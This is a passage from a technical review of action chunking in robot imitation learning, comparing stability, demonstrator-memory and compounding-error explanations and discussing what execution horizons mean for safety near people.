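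| Real system | New observation every step | Two chunks of 10 | One chunk of 20 | Shortest chunk that shrinks the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x' = 0.9x + u$ | 6.7 mm | 0.69 mm | 0.34 mm | 8 actions |
| $x' = 0.99x + u$ | 32 mm | 3.0 mm | 1.7 mm | 72 actions |
| $x' = 1.05x + u$ | 87 mm | 8.1 mm | 4.8 mm | none |

In the last row, the system is unstable by itself, so the error grows even when the policy does nothing. A ten-action chunk multiplies the error by about 2.8, and longer chunks can't bring that factor below 1. Only corrections in the right direction would help, which this policy doesn't make.

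Predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action, as model predictive control does, gives none of this protection. The first correction in every chunk is $0.2x$ regardless of the later actions, so the error again grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Zhang and colleagues stress that their minimum applies to the execution horizon, not the prediction horizon.

This conflicts with the timing calculations, in which the fastest cycle for the example arm was six actions. In the first system above, six-action chunks multiply the error by 1.07. An engineer who shortens the execution horizon to improve reaction time might therefore make the arm less accurate or even unstable.

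The proof supports short chunks only for robots whose errors die out quickly, because the chunk length it requires depends much more on $\rho$ than on $C$. In the proof, each chunk multiplies an error by at most $(1+L)C^2\ell\rho^{\ell-1}$. For the gripper example, with $C = 1$, $L = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this bound drops below 1 at 38 actions, although eight are actually enough. Doubling $C$ raises the required length to 54 actions, and doubling $C$ again raises it to 70, so the length grows only logarithmically in $C$. But if $\rho$ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the bound requires about 670 actions, or more than 13 seconds at 50 actions a second.

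### Where the stability comes from

On most arms, the tracking controller provides the stability that the theorem needs. Suppose that each action is a target position $p$ and that the controller closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. Then

$$x' = x + 0.1(p - x) = 0.9x + 0.1p$$

which is the gripper example with $u = 0.1p$. Two arms that start in different places and receive the same targets end up in the same place. If the actions were forces instead, a small difference in speed could persist, and the arms would drift further apart at every step. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, had already used low-level controllers in this way, to keep an imitating robot close to its demonstrations.

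A softer controller would do less harm if the robot hit someone's forearm, but it usually returns to the path more slowly. This moves $\rho$ closer to 1, so the theorem requires longer chunks.

The tracking controller also stabilises only the arm. If the gripper knocks a mug one centimetre to the side, the mug stays there, and repeating the planned motion won't bring it back. In a plain-language account of their work, Zhang and colleagues describe such objects as at worst marginally stable (errors neither grow nor fade). They consider the stability assumption reasonable for slow manipulation with position commands. But marginal stability means $\rho = 1$, where the required chunk length is infinite.

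Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how the gap from the undisturbed run changed over 24 steps. He counted a state as stable if the gap at least halved over those steps according to the fitted trend, and as unstable if it at least doubled, provided the trend was statistically clear. In the demonstrations for Tool Hang, a precise assembly task, 1.4% of the states were stable, 31.3% were unstable and the rest were neither. In every task, fewer than 6% of the states were stable.

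The gap typically widened over the first few steps and then levelled off, so the unstable share for Tool Hang rises to 65.6% if the measurement stops after eight steps. The constant $C$ in the theorem allows for a temporary rise, but the theorem also requires the gap to shrink afterwards. Goyal rarely saw this happen, so most of these errors are closer to the example of the displaced mug than to that of the arm returning to its path.

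Replanning at every step didn't solve the problem either. Only between 3 and 88 states per task counted as stable, and errors that grew during open-loop execution almost never shrank with feedback. Chunks could still help, since an error that stays the same size is better than one that grows by 10% per step. But these measurements make it doubtful that the theorem is the whole explanation.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

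For systems that are unstable without feedback, the lower bounds show that no remedy can work unless it changes the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no position controller to stabilize it.

Data that include mistakes and recoveries help. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, even on a system that needs feedback. In the gripper example, a single demonstration that passes through $x = 1$ would show that the right correction isn't 0.2.

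Zhang and colleagues propose a simple way to collect such data. While the demonstrator controls the robot, the software adds a small random disturbance to each command before the robot executes it, but records the original command. The robot drifts slightly off the path, and the recording includes the demonstrator's response. Random noise is efficient here because it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where the system amplifies errors most, which is where training examples are most useful.

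If the demonstrator can stabilise the system, and the dynamics and the policies are smooth, they prove that the trajectory error is at most proportional to $T$ times the demonstration error, where $T$ is the length of the task. This bound grows far more slowly than $2^T$. The guarantee requires a mixture of noisy and clean demonstrations, half and half in their main result, because noisy demonstrations alone may never include the noise-free path.

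On HalfCheetah, with strong enough noise, simple imitation performed about as well as DAgger and DART, two established methods that collect data over several rounds and adapt to the learned policy's mistakes. Recording the noisy commands instead of the clean ones ruined the result.

Noise improves the policy's feedback, whereas chunking limits how often the robot uses that feedback. Noise is more attractive for a robot near people, because better feedback would allow shorter cycles. The two combine poorly when chunks are long, since the policy would have to predict how the demonstrator would respond to disturbances that haven't happened yet. However, the demonstrators in these tests were trained policies in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks.

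### The Tool Hang experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their account of chunking on the simulated Tool Hang task, in which a robot arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. They wanted to rule out other explanations for why chunks help, such as the pauses, hidden information and varied routes in human demonstrations.

They therefore replaced the human with a trained policy that always produced the same action in the same state, and gave this expert and its imitators the complete state of the simulation instead of images. The imitators learned from 100 successful runs and predicted 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions at a time. Zhang and colleagues then varied how many of those actions the arm executed before the imitator predicted again. For each configuration, they trained three models and ran each 50 times.

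Executing somewhat more than one action per prediction greatly raised the success rate, whatever the prediction horizon. Predicting further ahead without executing more helped much less, and with only 50 demonstrations the benefit was harder to see. The success rate fell again for long chunks, which at 20 actions a second ran for up to about 1.6 seconds without feedback. Adding weak noise to half of the 50 demonstrations also helped.

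The experiment is good evidence that chunks can help even when the demonstrator has no memory and no hidden information. It doesn't establish that stability is the main reason chunks help robots that learn from people. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati and colleagues (2026) mainly credit the use of earlier observations, which contain less accumulated error. Zeng and colleagues point to demonstrators who rely on memory and policies that see too little of the past. The imitators in the experiment also had perfect information about the scene and faced no inference delay or unexpected events.

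### Which assumptions a safety case can accept

In the theorems, the state includes everything that affects the task, and a fixed rule determines the next state from the current one and the robot's command. A person who reaches into the workspace doesn't follow such a rule. Incremental stability also requires that two runs with the same commands become more alike over time. If someone stands beside the table in only one of the runs, no sequence of robot commands will make that difference shrink. The assumption of incremental stability is therefore false for claims about people in the workspace, and a safety case can't treat it as an approximation.

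A safety case also needs a limit on rare, severe events, but $J_{\text{traj}}$ is an average over starting states. If a deviation of 1 means a collision, a proven average of at most 0.01 per task would still permit a collision in one task out of a hundred, or about one a day for a robot that does a hundred tasks a day. Because each step counts for at most 1, a light bump and a broken wrist can also add the same amount to the average.

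Part of the chunking result holds in the worst case. If the assumptions are true, the chunked robot is stable for every pair of starting states, not just on average. But to use this result, someone would have to establish $L$ for a large neural network and show that the network's implicit internal model is stable. Zhang and colleagues didn't enforce that condition in their experiments. They trained ordinary networks that output several actions and found that chunking still improved performance, which is encouraging but not a guarantee.

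The assumption of perfectly repeatable dynamics is the easiest to relax. If unplanned disturbances change each command by at most $\delta$, the definition of incremental stability limits the resulting deviation to $C\delta/(1-\rho)$. With $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and disturbances of at most 1 mm per step, the gripper stays within 10 mm of where the chunk would have taken it without disturbances. This calculation needs only the constants of the arm and its tracking controller, which engineers can bound by analysis and check by measurement, with the heaviest permitted load in the gripper. A safety layer that checks chunks for collisions could then add 10 mm to the arm's outline on every side, regardless of how the model produced the chunk.

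## What controlled experiments show about how long to run without feedback

Researchers usually find a policy's best execution horizon by trying several. They train the policy once, change only how many actions of each chunk the robot executes, and count the successes. If the policy learned from human demonstrations, the success rate typically rises as the horizon grows, peaks, and then falls. Zeng and colleagues call this the success-horizon curve.

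The fall makes sense, because a robot that runs longer without new images corrects its mistakes later. The rise is harder to explain, because the curve has the same shape in simulation, where time stops while the model computes and inference delay can't be the cause. Two studies from August 2026 tested the other explanations and partly agree on the answer.

### Demonstrators with and without memory

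Zeng and colleagues suspected that the human demonstrations were the cause, because people steering a robot remember the last few seconds. A demonstrator might hold a table leg above its socket for a second to check the alignment, then push it in. Most policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames, which look the same throughout that second. Such demonstrations are non-Markovian, meaning that their actions depend on the past as well as on what is currently visible.

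Suppose the pause lasts ten frames, with the action "wait" in nine and "go" in one. A policy that copied these proportions exactly and chose again at every frame would have a one in ten chance of going each time. In 4% of cases it would still be waiting after 30 frames. Trained policies can do worse, because a policy that repeats a hesitation once tends to repeat it many times. If the robot instead executes a long chunk that starts just before the pause, the chunk contains the whole pause and the push that follows.

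Long chunks also prevent short loops, such as aligning, backing off and aligning again. A robot that executes ten actions per chunk can't get stuck in a loop of fewer than ten steps, because each chunk takes it past the point where the loop would start again.

To test this idea, Zeng and colleagues wrote two scripted demonstrators for a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a table leg, inserts it into a tabletop and screws it in. One, the memoryless demonstrator, chooses each movement from the current and previous states of the scene, and the policy also receives two frames. The other follows the same script but adds some human habits. It shifts its waypoints by amounts set at the start of each run, waits up to 16 steps before moving on to the next stage, and fidgets for up to three rounds before it grasps or inserts the leg. A person also recorded demonstrations. Each policy learned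 from 200 demonstrations of one kind, predicted 15 actions at a time and executed between 1 and 15 of them.

With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as the execution horizon grew, as usual. With the memoryless demonstrator, success was highest at a horizon of one action and declined almost steadily as the horizon grew. Adding the habits back to the script restored the rise and fall. The comparison between the two scripts is the cleanest evidence in the study because they differ only in the habits.

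The other three simulated tasks were pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a gear onto a shaft so that it meshes with its neighbours, and completing four of seven kitchen chores. In all three, performance peaked at an intermediate horizon with human data and at a horizon of one action with data from a memoryless scripted demonstrator. These comparisons isolate the effect of memory a little less well, since a person probably differs from a script in other ways too.

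The failures at short horizons also fit the explanation. The arm hovered over the table leg and kept repeating its approach without closing the gripper. In the kitchen, it headed for the light switch, then abruptly turned towards a nearby knob and collided.

Constant feedback helped once memory was no longer a factor, which is surprising because nothing in these four tasks moves by itself. It helped because the robot makes mistakes even in a still scene. At long horizons it missed the socket, or failed to adjust when the tabletop slid away while it was screwing in the leg, whereas at short horizons it re-aimed in time.

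### More data and corrections

The main rival explanation is that compounding error causes the rise. If it did, anything that reduces this error should help most at short horizons and move the peak towards a horizon of one action.

More data is the simplest way to reduce compounding error. With only 100 demonstrations, the policy that learned from the memoryless demonstrator did best when it executed four actions per chunk. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations shifted results only slightly in favour of shorter horizons. Compounding error can therefore make chunks useful when data are scarce, even if the demonstrator has no memory. Datasets of 50 to 100 demonstrations are still common in robotics research, so many published results may come from this low-data regime.

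Zeng and colleagues also tried HG-DAgger, which adds corrections for the policy's own mistakes. They ran each policy until it had failed 50 times, and a person marked when each failed attempt started to go wrong. The scripted demonstrator then took over from that moment and finished the task, and they added 40 of these corrections to the training data. They did this for three rounds at five horizons with both demonstrators, which meant marking 1,500 failures by hand.

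The corrections moved the peak slightly towards shorter horizons for the memoryless demonstrator, with no noticeable change for the other demonstrator. They mostly fixed clumsy errors such as missed insertions. The endless aligning remained, which makes sense because the demonstrator who supplied the corrections still had the same hidden habits.

Adding noise during data collection, the remedy Zhang and colleagues proposed, raised success at some settings but didn't clearly move the peak either. The noise also makes it harder for the policy to infer what the demonstrator was doing, so this was not a clean test. All of these tests used only the table-leg task. Their error bars cover chance variation over 500 runs per setting, but not variation between training runs.

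### Giving the policy a memory

If missing memory is the problem, a policy that receives more past frames should need less open-loop execution. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, a policy with two frames did best at six actions per chunk, while policies with 16 or 20 frames, which cover up to two seconds, did best at one or two.

With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with human habits, policies that used 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-frame policy, which executed six actions at a time, reached 90.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points and is the best of several checkpoints (saved versions of the model), so the difference could easily be chance. More usefully, the robot could take new images at least twice as often without lowering its success rate.

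Zeng and colleagues then tested a real two-armed robot that executes ten actions a second. One task was to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle into the cap, and the other was to slide a paper slip into a bag barely wider than the slip. They ran each combination 20 times.

| Frames of history | Actions executed | Time until the next chunk | One pill | Slip into bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 s | 50% | 60% |
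| 2 | 4 | 0.4 s | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 s | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 s | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.4 s | 80% | 70% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 s | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.2 s | 75% | 75% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.4 s | 70% | 65% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.8 s | 60% | 65% |

Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval is 69.9% to 97.2% for the 90% result and 53.1% to 88.8% for the best two-frame result on the same task. Even with both tasks pooled, the best long-history setting succeeded in 35 of 40 trials and the best short-history setting in 31 of 40, which doesn't establish that memory improves the robot's performance.

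The evidence is much stronger for the reversal, in which frequent replanning hurt the policies with little memory on these tasks and helped those with more. Replanning after every two actions instead of every eight reduced pooled successes from 31 to 22 for policies with two frames of memory, but raised them from 23 to 35 for policies with eight. Chance is unlikely to have produced both changes.

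A longer history can also reduce success. At the shortest horizon, policies did worse with twelve frames than with eight, and in one version of the block-pushing task success dropped substantially as the history grew. A longer history means more possible inputs, so training covers a smaller share of them. With 200 demonstrations from the script with habits, long-history policies still did poorly at horizons below four. Results also depended heavily on the choice of checkpoint. On the pill task, using the last checkpoint gave success rates up to 40% lower than using an earlier one.

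### Acting on old observations

When a robot executes actions in chunks, it makes fewer decisions and bases most of its actions on an image that is a few steps old. The second study, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, used delayed policies to separate these two effects.

A delayed policy runs the model on a new image at every step, but the robot executes an action predicted from an older image. With a delay of five steps, for example, the robot executes the sixth action of the chunk predicted five steps ago. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as a policy that executes one action at a time. If it performs as well as a policy that executes chunks, making fewer decisions can't be the reason chunks work.

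Lazzati and colleagues tested this on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Executing one action per observation succeeded in 68.9% of runs, executing chunks succeeded in 89.2%, and the delayed policy succeeded in 94.0%.

On held-out demonstrations, the model predicted actions most accurately from an image ten steps, or half a second, old. Part of the reason is again the demonstrator's memory. In principle, a memoryless demonstrator could not produce this result, because the current image would contain everything that determines the action. In one task, the demonstrator paused after reaching a drawer handle. An image from before the pause shows the arm still approaching, and the arm's position indicates how much of the pause is left. The policy that used current images predicted about as well as the delayed one except around that pause.

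The rest of the answer is compounding error. A robot usually starts a task in a familiar state and drifts away from the demonstrations as it goes, so an older image contains less of the drift. Lazzati and colleagues turned this into a bound. Suppose the robot is a distance $e$ from where the demonstrator would be. They assume that the system doesn't enlarge this gap by itself, and that the policy's action changes by no more than the state does. If the policy acts on the current state, its next action can be wrong by $e$, and the gap can double at every step. If the next $k$ actions are all based on states with a gap of at most $e$, each of them adds at most $e$, and after $k$ steps the gap is at most $(k+1)e$. Over a task of $H$ steps, the worst-case growth is therefore

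$$2^H \;\text{ for one action at a time,} \qquad (k+1)^{H/k} \;\text{ for chunks or delays of } k \text{ steps}$$

For 100 steps, the first number is about $10^{30}$. The second is about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ for $k = 10$ and 2,601 for $k = 50$. These are worst-case values, far too large to predict what a real robot does, but the same bound applies to chunks and delays.

The gripper example from the theorems gives more realistic numbers. Its policy pushes the wrong way, with corrections that start at $0.2x$ and weaken by a fifth at each step. With a delay of $d$ steps, the error follows

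$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + 0.2\,(0.8)^d\, x_{t-d}$$

and it shrinks if the two coefficients add up to less than 1, which they do from $d = 4$. With chunks, the error shrank from eight actions on, and the observations behind those eight actions are on average 3.5 steps old. In this example at least, the age of the observation accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

### When a fixed delay isn't enough

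A fixed delay worked less well on four tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark. On Robomimic's Tool Hang assembly task, it reached 51.6%, compared with 28.0% for one action at a time and 75.2% for chunks.

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call implicit ensembling. An ensemble is a group of predictors with different errors, and using several usually gives better results than relying on one. A model trained to predict chunks must predict the same action from the current image, the one before it, and so on. In effect it contains many predictors, each based on a different image, and a fixed delay uses only one of them.

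In one experiment, the robot executes the action that the model predicted for the current moment from an image 0 to 9 steps old, with the image's age chosen at random at each step. The robot uses all ten predictors this way without ever committing to a sequence of actions.

| Success rate | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
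| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Random delays come close to chunks or beat them in every row. Lazzati and colleagues found the same on a real arm, running each method 50 times on each of three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl. The fixed delay beat one action at a time but generally fell short of chunks, while the random delay matched or beat chunks.

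One of their results doesn't fit the ensemble explanation well. Averaging the predictions, a standard way to use an ensemble, predicted the held-out actions more accurately than a single delay did, but it succeeded in only 42.2% of runs on Tool Hang, less than the fixed delay. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the randomness itself is critical. Random delays may help the robot escape the loops that Zeng and colleagues observed, but neither study tested this.

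Ensembles of five separately trained models worked better still, raising success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5% and on Tool Hang from 75.2% to 87.6%. The Tool Hang result came from executing five actions per chunk, with a randomly chosen model each time. Cutting the horizon from ten actions to five lowered a single model's success on Tool Hang from 75.2% to 65.2%, but did not lower the ensemble's.

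### Where the accounts agree and clash

Both studies find that people use memory when they demonstrate tasks, and that this hurts a policy that acts only on the latest images. They also find that compounding error matters most when data are scarce. On Libero-90, the advantage of chunks of actions over single actions shrank from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50.

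The two studies disagree about how much memory matters. Lazzati and colleagues estimated how much the demonstrator relied on memory in each Libero-90 task, and found little correlation with how much chunks helped. Zeng and colleagues found that memory largely determines the best horizon. Zeng and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they changed the demonstrator's memory deliberately, while Lazzati and colleagues compared tasks that differ in many other ways. The Lazzati estimate also averages over whole demonstrations, so it hardly reflects a single short pause, which can be enough to trap the robot. On the other hand, compounding error may well dominate with 50 demonstrations per task.

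The amount of data probably also explains their different views on longer histories. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a long history usually perform very poorly, and they doubt that history alone could provide the other benefits of chunks. Zeng and colleagues got good results with long histories, but they used at least 200 demonstrations for most single tasks and, on some tasks, a network designed to handle long histories.

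Zhang and colleagues' stability account is harder to reconcile with the results of Zeng and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' Tool Hang experiment, chunks helped even though the demonstrator had no memory and the policy received the complete state. Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict. The first, that 100 demonstrations were too few, is plausible because a longer horizon also worked better with their own memoryless demonstrator at 100 demonstrations.

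The second explanation is that keeping only the demonstrator's successful attempts, about 70% of the total, may have made the data depend on the past. This seems unlikely here because the demonstrator always chose the same action in the same state. Discarding its failures therefore changes which states appear in the data, but not which action goes with each state.

In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, frequent replanning clearly helped robots recover. This also seems to conflict with Goyal's finding that replanning at every step rarely shrinks an error. But Goyal measured whether a disturbed run returns to the path of an undisturbed one, and a robot can hang up a tool without returning to that path. He also didn't train his policies to recover from disturbances, which he suggests is necessary.

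Goyal's other main finding is that errors grow quickly for a few steps and then level off. This may be partly due to how the simulated arms move. Lazzati and colleagues observed that the arm in the Square task takes about four steps to reach a commanded position, so some of the early growth could occur just because the arm is still carrying out the altered command.

An experiment on Tool Hang could distinguish between the accounts. It would need a memoryless demonstrator that almost always succeeds, a version of it with added pauses, and policies trained on 100, 200 and 1,000 demonstrations from each. The arm would run once with position commands, so that the tracking controller stabilises it, and once with force commands.

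If memory is the main reason for chunks, the best horizon for the memoryless demonstrator should fall to one action as the data grow. If stability is the main reason, longer horizons should keep helping with position commands, even at 1,000 demonstrations, but should hurt performance with force commands. An ensemble of policies that each predict one action from the current state would test the third account. If that account is right, the ensemble should come close to the success rate of chunks without using old observations.

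### What this means for a robot near people

These results weaken a common justification for long stretches without feedback. Suppose the safety case for the example arm states that the arm must run for half a second between images to do its task. An assessor could reasonably ask whether it needs the half second or whether memory would be enough. If open-loop execution mostly makes up for missing memory, the designers can make up for it another way and shorten the arm's reaction time.

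A longer history requires more data and careful choice of checkpoints. Removing pauses from the demonstrations takes less work and may help a lot. Lazzati and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for Libero, which on one set of tasks succeeded in 96.7% of runs with single actions and 97.8% with chunks of ten. Their own, much smaller models succeeded in only 58.1% of runs on the same tasks with single actions. They suspect the gap is partly because the pauses had been removed from π0.5's data, though its extensive earlier training may matter as much. On two other sets of tasks, π0.5's success rate was still five to eight percentage points lower with single actions than with chunks.

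Compared with executing actions in chunks, delayed policies shorten the worst-case response time but not the average. At 20 actions a second, ignoring computing time, a robot that executes ten-action chunks takes between 0 and 500 ms to respond to a hand. With a fixed delay of five steps, it always responds after 250 to 300 ms. A random delay is less attractive near people because, even if the first response comes quickly, some commands still come from images without the hand for almost half a second afterwards. The arm could therefore back away in one step and advance in the next.

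Delayed policies also have to call the model for every action, which is more often than the example arm can manage. At 50 to 60 commands a second, Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks. The delayed policies did much better when the robot executed actions in groups of five, probably because people adjust their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so several successive actions at these rates belong to the same human decision. Five actions take 100 ms on the example arm, close to its shortest possible cycle of 120 ms. This suggests that very short cycles might work on such an arm, but nobody in these studies tested a large model on a real robot with cycles that short.

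*Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026) cites both studies as showing that a model predicts a motion better as a whole than one action at a time. It proposes a method that extends the execution horizon, so the robot runs for longer without feedback and needs fewer model calls. But Lazzati and colleagues found that single actions from a well-chosen delay were easier to predict than whole chunks, and Zeng and colleagues argue for shorter horizons. Neither study shows that longer horizons are safe.

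All of these experiments measure task success, which is a poor guide to harm. An arm that hovers above a table leg until time runs out counts as a failure, just like one that swerves into a kitchen cabinet. A run can count as a success even if the arm knocks something over. At short horizons, many failures involved hovering, while at long horizons the arm more often missed its target or kept going after something had slipped. The horizon with the fewest failures may therefore not have the fewest dangerous ones.

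No person reached into the workspace in any of these tests, so they probably understate the value of quick reactions. The number of runs would also be small for a safety claim even if someone had recorded every collision. Even 500 runs without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 0.6% per run.

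## How sensor noise and execution errors are handled, and how well this works in tests

Most experiments on execution horizons used simulations with clean images and stationary objects. Real robots have noisy sensors, so the estimated position of a cup may be off by a few millimetres. Friction, a heavy load or a cable dragging on the arm can make the robot's motion differ from the command. The scene can also change, for example when someone moves the cup.

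The tracking controller corrects only the errors that the joint sensors measure, such as an elbow that friction holds half a degree short of its commanded angle. It can't detect a bent finger, a cup slipping out of the grip or a robot base knocked out of position, because the joint angles stay the same. It also can't correct for camera noise or a moved cup. If the model locates the cup 3 mm too far left, the controller still moves the arm to that position.

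Everything else needs new images, and noise affects how often the robot should act on them.

### Correcting from a noisy sensor

Suppose a gripper has to stay above a mark on a table, and its position drifts by a random step of 1 mm (one standard deviation) between commands. A camera measures the offset with an independent error of 3 mm each time. Every $h$ steps, the robot moves back by the full amount of the latest reading.

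Straight after a correction, the gripper is off by exactly the camera's error, which has a mean square of 9 mm². Each step of drift then adds 1 mm². Averaged over the $h$ steps that follow, the mean squared error is

$$9 + \frac{h+1}{2}$$

Each correction undoes the previous camera error and $h$ steps of drift, and it introduces a new camera error, so its mean square is $9 + h + 9$. Dividing by $h$ gives an effort per step of $18/h + 1$.

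| Method | Typical error | Effort per step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading, every step | 3.2 mm | 19 mm² |
| Raw reading, every 25 steps | 4.7 mm | 1.7 mm² |
| Filtered readings, every step | 1.9 mm | 1 mm² |
| Filtered readings, every 25 steps | 3.9 mm | 1 mm² |

On the example arm, the half second between images spans 25 steps. Correcting at every step is more accurate, even though the camera error is three times the size of a drift step. But it takes 11 times the effort, and 18 of the 19 units of effort come from camera errors. On a real arm, this would look like constant shaking.

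The robot does much better if it doesn't rely on single readings. A Kalman filter, the standard way to combine a prediction with a noisy measurement, weights each by its reliability. Let $P$ be the mean squared error just before a reading. The reading lowers it by $P^2/(P+9)$, and the next step of drift raises it by 1. The two balance when $P^2 = P + 9$, which gives $P = 3.5$ mm², or a typical error of 1.9 mm. The robot then corrects by $P/(P+9)$, or 28%, of each reading.

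Filtering needs some memory of earlier readings. When the robot corrects at every step, the gripper's position provides that memory, because it reflects all the earlier corrections. A robot that corrects every 25 steps has to store an estimate between corrections. Its error is still twice as large as when correcting at every step, because the gripper drifts for half a second without correction.

The filter can't remove an error that is the same in every reading, so if the camera is 5 mm out of line, the gripper settles 5 mm from the mark. If the mark moves 50 mm, the filtered robot covers only 28% of the remaining distance per step and needs seven steps to get within 5 mm, whereas the robot that uses raw readings needs one. Smoothing out noise slows any system's response to real changes, and this tradeoff comes up in every method below.

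### Averaging plans or choosing between them

A trajectory generator has no explicit noise filter, although it might learn one if given a longer history of images. For generators that predict chunks of actions, the closest equivalent is ACT's temporal averaging, which blends the predictions from overlapping chunks. If two predictions describe the same plan and have independent errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the error by about 30%.

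Averaging fails when two good plans differ, because the average of a route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right goes straight into it. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, tested an equal mix of old and new predictions on seven simulated tasks. It improved results on several tasks and worsened them on two, and they attribute the worse results to such conflicts.

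Their own method picks one plan instead of blending several. At every step, the model generates 16 candidate chunks from the latest observation, and the software scores each one in two ways. Backward coherence measures how close the candidate is to the chunk chosen at the previous step, with less weight on actions further in the future. Forward contrast favours candidates that resemble the model's other samples and differ from those of an early, half-trained version of the same model. The robot executes only the first action of the best candidate.

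Sampling many candidates helps the robot stick to its plan. If a random new chunk continues the old plan one time in five, at least one of 16 candidates continues it 97% of the time. The robot can therefore take a new image at every step without alternating between left and right.

On the seven tasks, this raised success by 32% on average, in relative terms, over executing the first action of a single random chunk. Liu and colleagues also tested a different policy, VQ-BeT, on pushing the T-shaped block while they disturbed the robot's actions:

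| Success rate | No noise | Noise level 1.0 | Noise level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, one sample | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Open-loop, best of many | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| New observation every step, one sample | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| New observation every step, best of many | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Without noise, open-loop execution clearly outperformed closed-loop execution, even when the closed-loop controller chose among candidates. With noise, closed-loop execution did better. At the highest noise level, frequent observations raised the success rate by 16.5 percentage points with a single sample, and choosing among candidates added only 2.2 more, so most of the robustness came from feedback. Choosing among candidates also roughly doubled computing time, from 13 to 26 ms per call.

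Liu and colleagues explain the reversal with a pair of inequalities. They compare two policies that receive the same number of past observations, one of which executes $d$ more actions per chunk than the other. At the end of a chunk, the short-horizon policy has newer observations. The long-horizon policy has older ones, which may contain clues about the demonstrator's plan, such as when a pause began. Let $\Delta$ be the long-horizon policy's prediction error minus the short-horizon policy's. In simplified notation,

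$$\alpha_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{old}}\, q_{\text{old}} \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{new}}\, q_{\text{new}} - \alpha_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how much the newer or older observations improve the prediction. A policy that lacks them has to infer what happened, where $\epsilon$ is the largest loss from a wrong inference and $q$ is an upper bound on the probability of a wrong inference.

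If the world is fully predictable and the model has learned it well, $q_{\text{new}}$ is zero, so $\Delta$ is at most $-\alpha_{\text{old}}$ and the long horizon is better. If recent events are hard to predict and the distant past hardly matters, $\Delta$ is at least about $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ and the short horizon is better. A small drop in predictability can raise $q_{\text{new}}$ sharply. For a model that knows the true odds, five extra steps give $q_{\text{new}} = 0.10$ when the expected next state occurs with probability 0.99, and 0.65 when that probability is 0.9.

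A toy simulation followed this pattern. A demonstrator walked along a line of 11 positions and paused in the middle. When every step succeeded, a horizon of ten actions reproduced the pauses perfectly. When 20% of steps failed, a horizon of five actions worked best, and when 40% failed, a horizon of one did. Because $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are hard to measure for a real task, engineers can use the inequalities to understand why the horizon matters but not to choose one.

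### Shortening the chunk when something looks wrong

Noise and the need for precision also vary within a task. A long chunk does less harm when the robot is carrying a cup across a table than when it is grasping the handle. Several methods therefore change the execution horizon while the robot is running.

In *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) run the model at every step and compare the first action of the new chunk with the next action in the queue. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.97 or 0.99, depending on the setting, the robot keeps the old chunk; otherwise it switches to the new one. They combine this with self-guidance, which pushes each refining step away from what the model would have generated from the previous observation, so that the current observation has more influence.

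On the block-pushing task, the score is the share of the target area that the block covers. Without noise, their method scored 0.82, compared with 0.65 for Bidirectional Decoding, 0.50 for a plain diffusion policy and 0.46 for temporal averaging. At the highest of three noise levels, their method scored 0.26 and the other three each scored 0.20, so most of its advantage had disappeared.

It isn't entirely clear whether this test disturbs the robot's actions or moves the block. The main text by So and colleagues describes the noise as disturbed actions, but their implementation notes describe a block that slides in a fixed direction at constant speed. They cite Bidirectional Decoding for both. The difference matters because joint sensors can detect a disturbed motion, but detecting a sliding block requires a camera.

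Cosine similarity compares only direction, which is a drawback near people. If the actions are displacements and the new plan goes the same way at a tenth of the speed, the similarity is still 1, and the robot keeps moving at the old speed.

Running the full model at every step is also too slow for most VLAs. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan et al., 2026) uses a much smaller network of 40 million parameters to predict how the image features should change after each action, and compares the prediction with the actual change. If the mismatch stays well above its recent median for several steps, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and calls the full model again. A correction term then steers the new chunk back towards the intended motion.

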